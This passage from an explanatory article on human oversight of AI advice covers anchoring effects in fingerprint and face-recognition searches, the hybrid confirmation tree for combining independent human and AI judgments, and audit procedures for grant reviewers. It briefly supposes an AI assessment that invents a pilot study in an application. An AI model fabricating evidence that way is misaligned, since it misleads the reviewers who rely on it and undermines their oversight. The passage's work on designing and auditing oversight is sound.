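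The matching print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When they identified the wrong person, they tended to pick someone from the top of the list, even though the right print was sometimes further down. The computer's similarity scores for the matching prints had no detectable effect.

Scores did matter in a more recent experiment on face recognition. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with three possible matches. A face looked more similar to the offender's when participants believed the software had found a strong resemblance, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. None of the three was the offender, but participants picked one of them 74% of the time in that task.

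Neither experiment recorded whether people had rejected a suggestion. An examiner can decide against the top candidate without seeing the list's order as advice, so she may have no reason to guard against its influence. Shuffling the list would remove this influence, but neither experiment tested this. Examiners would also need to make more comparisons to find the right candidate, because the top candidate in an unshuffled list is usually the right one when the database contains a match.

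### Combining answers that never met

The surest protection is blinding, which means not showing the reviewer the AI's answer. An organization can do this and still use the AI. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer the same yes/no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing either response, and that answer is final.

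The researchers applied this rule to 10 existing data sets with 41,809 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In every data set, the rule was more accurate than people who received the AI's answer as advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

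A worked example shows where the improvement comes from. Write h for the accuracy of each person and a for the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The accuracy of the tree is then

h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of cases. Only the person is right in 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, and only the AI is right in 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. The second person decides the 38% of cases where they disagree and gets 70% of them right, which adds 26.6 points and brings overall accuracy to 82.6%.

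People who receive the AI's answer as advice would do worse. On average across the data sets, people who were wrong switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and people who were right kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. At these rates, the same person and AI would be right about 75% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

The tree depends on people being reasonably good at the task. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree does better than the AI alone only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time. In one data set, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and were right just 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, a tree with these people and this AI would be right about 69% of the time. This was also the only task on which the tree ever did worse than AI advice, and it did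 so only in comparisons where the AI also gave people explanations or examples.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a case that misleads one judge often misleads others. The table shows how this changes the results in the example if each person is still right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

| Assumption | Accuracy of the tree | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 82.6% | 38% |
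| Everyone gets the same 10% of cases wrong | 82.1% | 26% |
| Everyone gets the same 20% of cases wrong | 78.8% | 10% |
| The second person repeats the first person's answer half of the time | 76.3% | 38% |

When everyone gets the same cases wrong, the person and the AI agree on the wrong answer and nobody checks it. The tree also takes less work to run because it needs fewer second opinions. A manager who sees disagreements fall from 38% to 10% might conclude that the reviewers and the AI have improved, even though they are making the same mistakes. In the bottom row, the second person adds little because she tends to share the first person's errors. This could happen if they had the same training or if she knew what the first person had said.

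In the data sets, people apparently tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person was right 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time. If errors were independent, these figures should be about equal.

As a result, the tree did about 12 percentage points worse than AI advice on the cases the AI got wrong. It still did better overall because it was about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. This matters for oversight, where the main task is often to catch an AI's mistakes. Judging independently keeps the AI from swaying people, but someone who has already given the right answer may be more likely to keep it when the AI disagrees than someone new to the case would be to find it.

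The researchers calculated the tree's results from answers that people had already given, so nobody worked as a second person. In real use, a second person consulted only after a disagreement would know that the case was contested. On a yes/no question, this wouldn't tell her which answer the AI had given, but it might make her more cautious. The organization could hide the disagreement by also sending her some cases on which the first person and the AI had agreed.

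The tree also needs adjusting for scores, since two independent scores seldom match exactly. The funder could average the reviewer's 5 and the AI's 9, or give the AI a smaller weight if its record is poor. It could then ask for a second reviewer whenever the scores differ by more than, say, three points. The AI would still affect the result, but only as much as the funder decided in advance.

### What to do when the reviewer has already seen a bad suggestion

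If a grant reviewer sees the AI's 9 and then discovers that the AI invented the pilot study, it is too late to hide the answer from her. She can't know what she would have thought without seeing it, but the funder can ask someone who hasn't seen it. The procedure below combines steps from research on human oversight and forensic science. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | Tested or inferred | Cost |
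|---|---|---|
| Log what the reviewer saw, when she saw it and why she rejected it | Inferred | A short note per item |
| Give the item to a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's assessment | Partly tested: people who hadn't seen a wrong AI answer judged better | One full review |
| Hide the AI's score and the first reviewer's score until she has recorded her own | Partly tested for the AI's score; inferred for the first reviewer's | Very little |
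| Ask a third reviewer to decide if the two reviewers differ widely | Inferred from calculations with yes/no questions | One more review in some cases |
| Have reviewers who never saw the AI's assessments rescore a random sample | Inferred; experiments use the same comparison | One review per sampled item |

The log has to cover more than the final decision. Huang and colleagues propose such a record for accountants, containing the accountant's independent estimate, the AI's output with links to its sources, the checks she made, and a signed conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and which she rejected. They haven't tested whether this record improves anyone's judgment, and they warn that mandatory checks can become a formality.

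The new reviewer should not know what the first one decided. Dror argues that a verifier who knows the original result is not independent, because the same influences can produce the same error again. He cites a 2024 Oregon court ruling that barred prosecutors from saying a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner had known that conclusion beforehand.

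The new reviewer doesn't need to know about the invented pilot study, since it isn't in the application. If the first reviewer found a real problem, such as an error in the budget, the funder can tell the new reviewer after she has recorded her score. She can then revise the score, and the log will show why.

Someone who has never seen this assessment may still have learned the AI's habits from hundreds of others, as happened to people who kept making an AI's mistakes after researchers switched it off. It would therefore make sense for the funder to keep a few reviewers away from the assistant entirely. This is an inference from short experiments, and those reviewers would have to do all their work without the AI's help.

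Fresh reviews of known errors take fairly little time. Suppose the funder receives 1,000 applications, each review takes half an hour, and reviewers catch a bad AI assessment in 80 of them. Giving those 80 a fresh review and randomly auditing another 50 would add 130 reviews, or 65 hours, before any third opinions. Using the confirmation tree for every application would add 190 hours if reviewers and the AI disagreed as often as in the worked example.

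The audit is necessary because the other steps begin only after someone has noticed an error. It should compare each reviewer's score with a score from someone who never saw the AI's assessment, and measure how much closer the reviewer's score is to the AI's. A plain average of the differences between the two people's scores could hide the AI's influence if it scored some applications too high and others too low, because the shifts would cancel out.

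With 50 applications, the funder could detect only a fairly large influence. If individual reviewers' scores typically vary by one point, the difference between two reviewers varies by about 1.4 points. The average over 50 applications then has a standard error of 1.4 ÷ √50, or 0.2 points, so the funder could detect an average shift of about 0.4 points. To detect a shift of 0.1 points, it would need about 800 applications. A small funder may never have enough applications to measure a small influence, but a company that collects thousands of ratings a week could easily measure one.

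An audit should also count the good advice that people would lose without the AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates this with invented figures for cancer screening. In its example, among 10,000 patients, using an AI causes doctors to miss 100 cancers they would otherwise have found and to find 250 they would otherwise have missed.

Lehner and Yeo assume that investigations would trace 80% of the misses to the AI but only 1% of the discoveries, because hospitals rarely investigate a correct diagnosis. The hospital would then know of 80 patients the AI had harmed and two or three it had helped, and might abandon a system that was saving lives. A log of rejected suggestions is similarly one-sided because it records only the advice that reviewers thought was bad.

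Lehner and Yeo recommend having different doctors read the images with and without the AI, so that no one has to judge an image as if she had never seen the AI's answer. This measures the net effect, which in their example is 1.5 more cancers found per 100 patients, but doesn't show which patients the AI helped or harmed. To estimate how often a rejected suggestion still sways reviewers, the funder would also need to record which suggestions they rejected and account for how people who reject a suggestion tend to differ from those who accept it.
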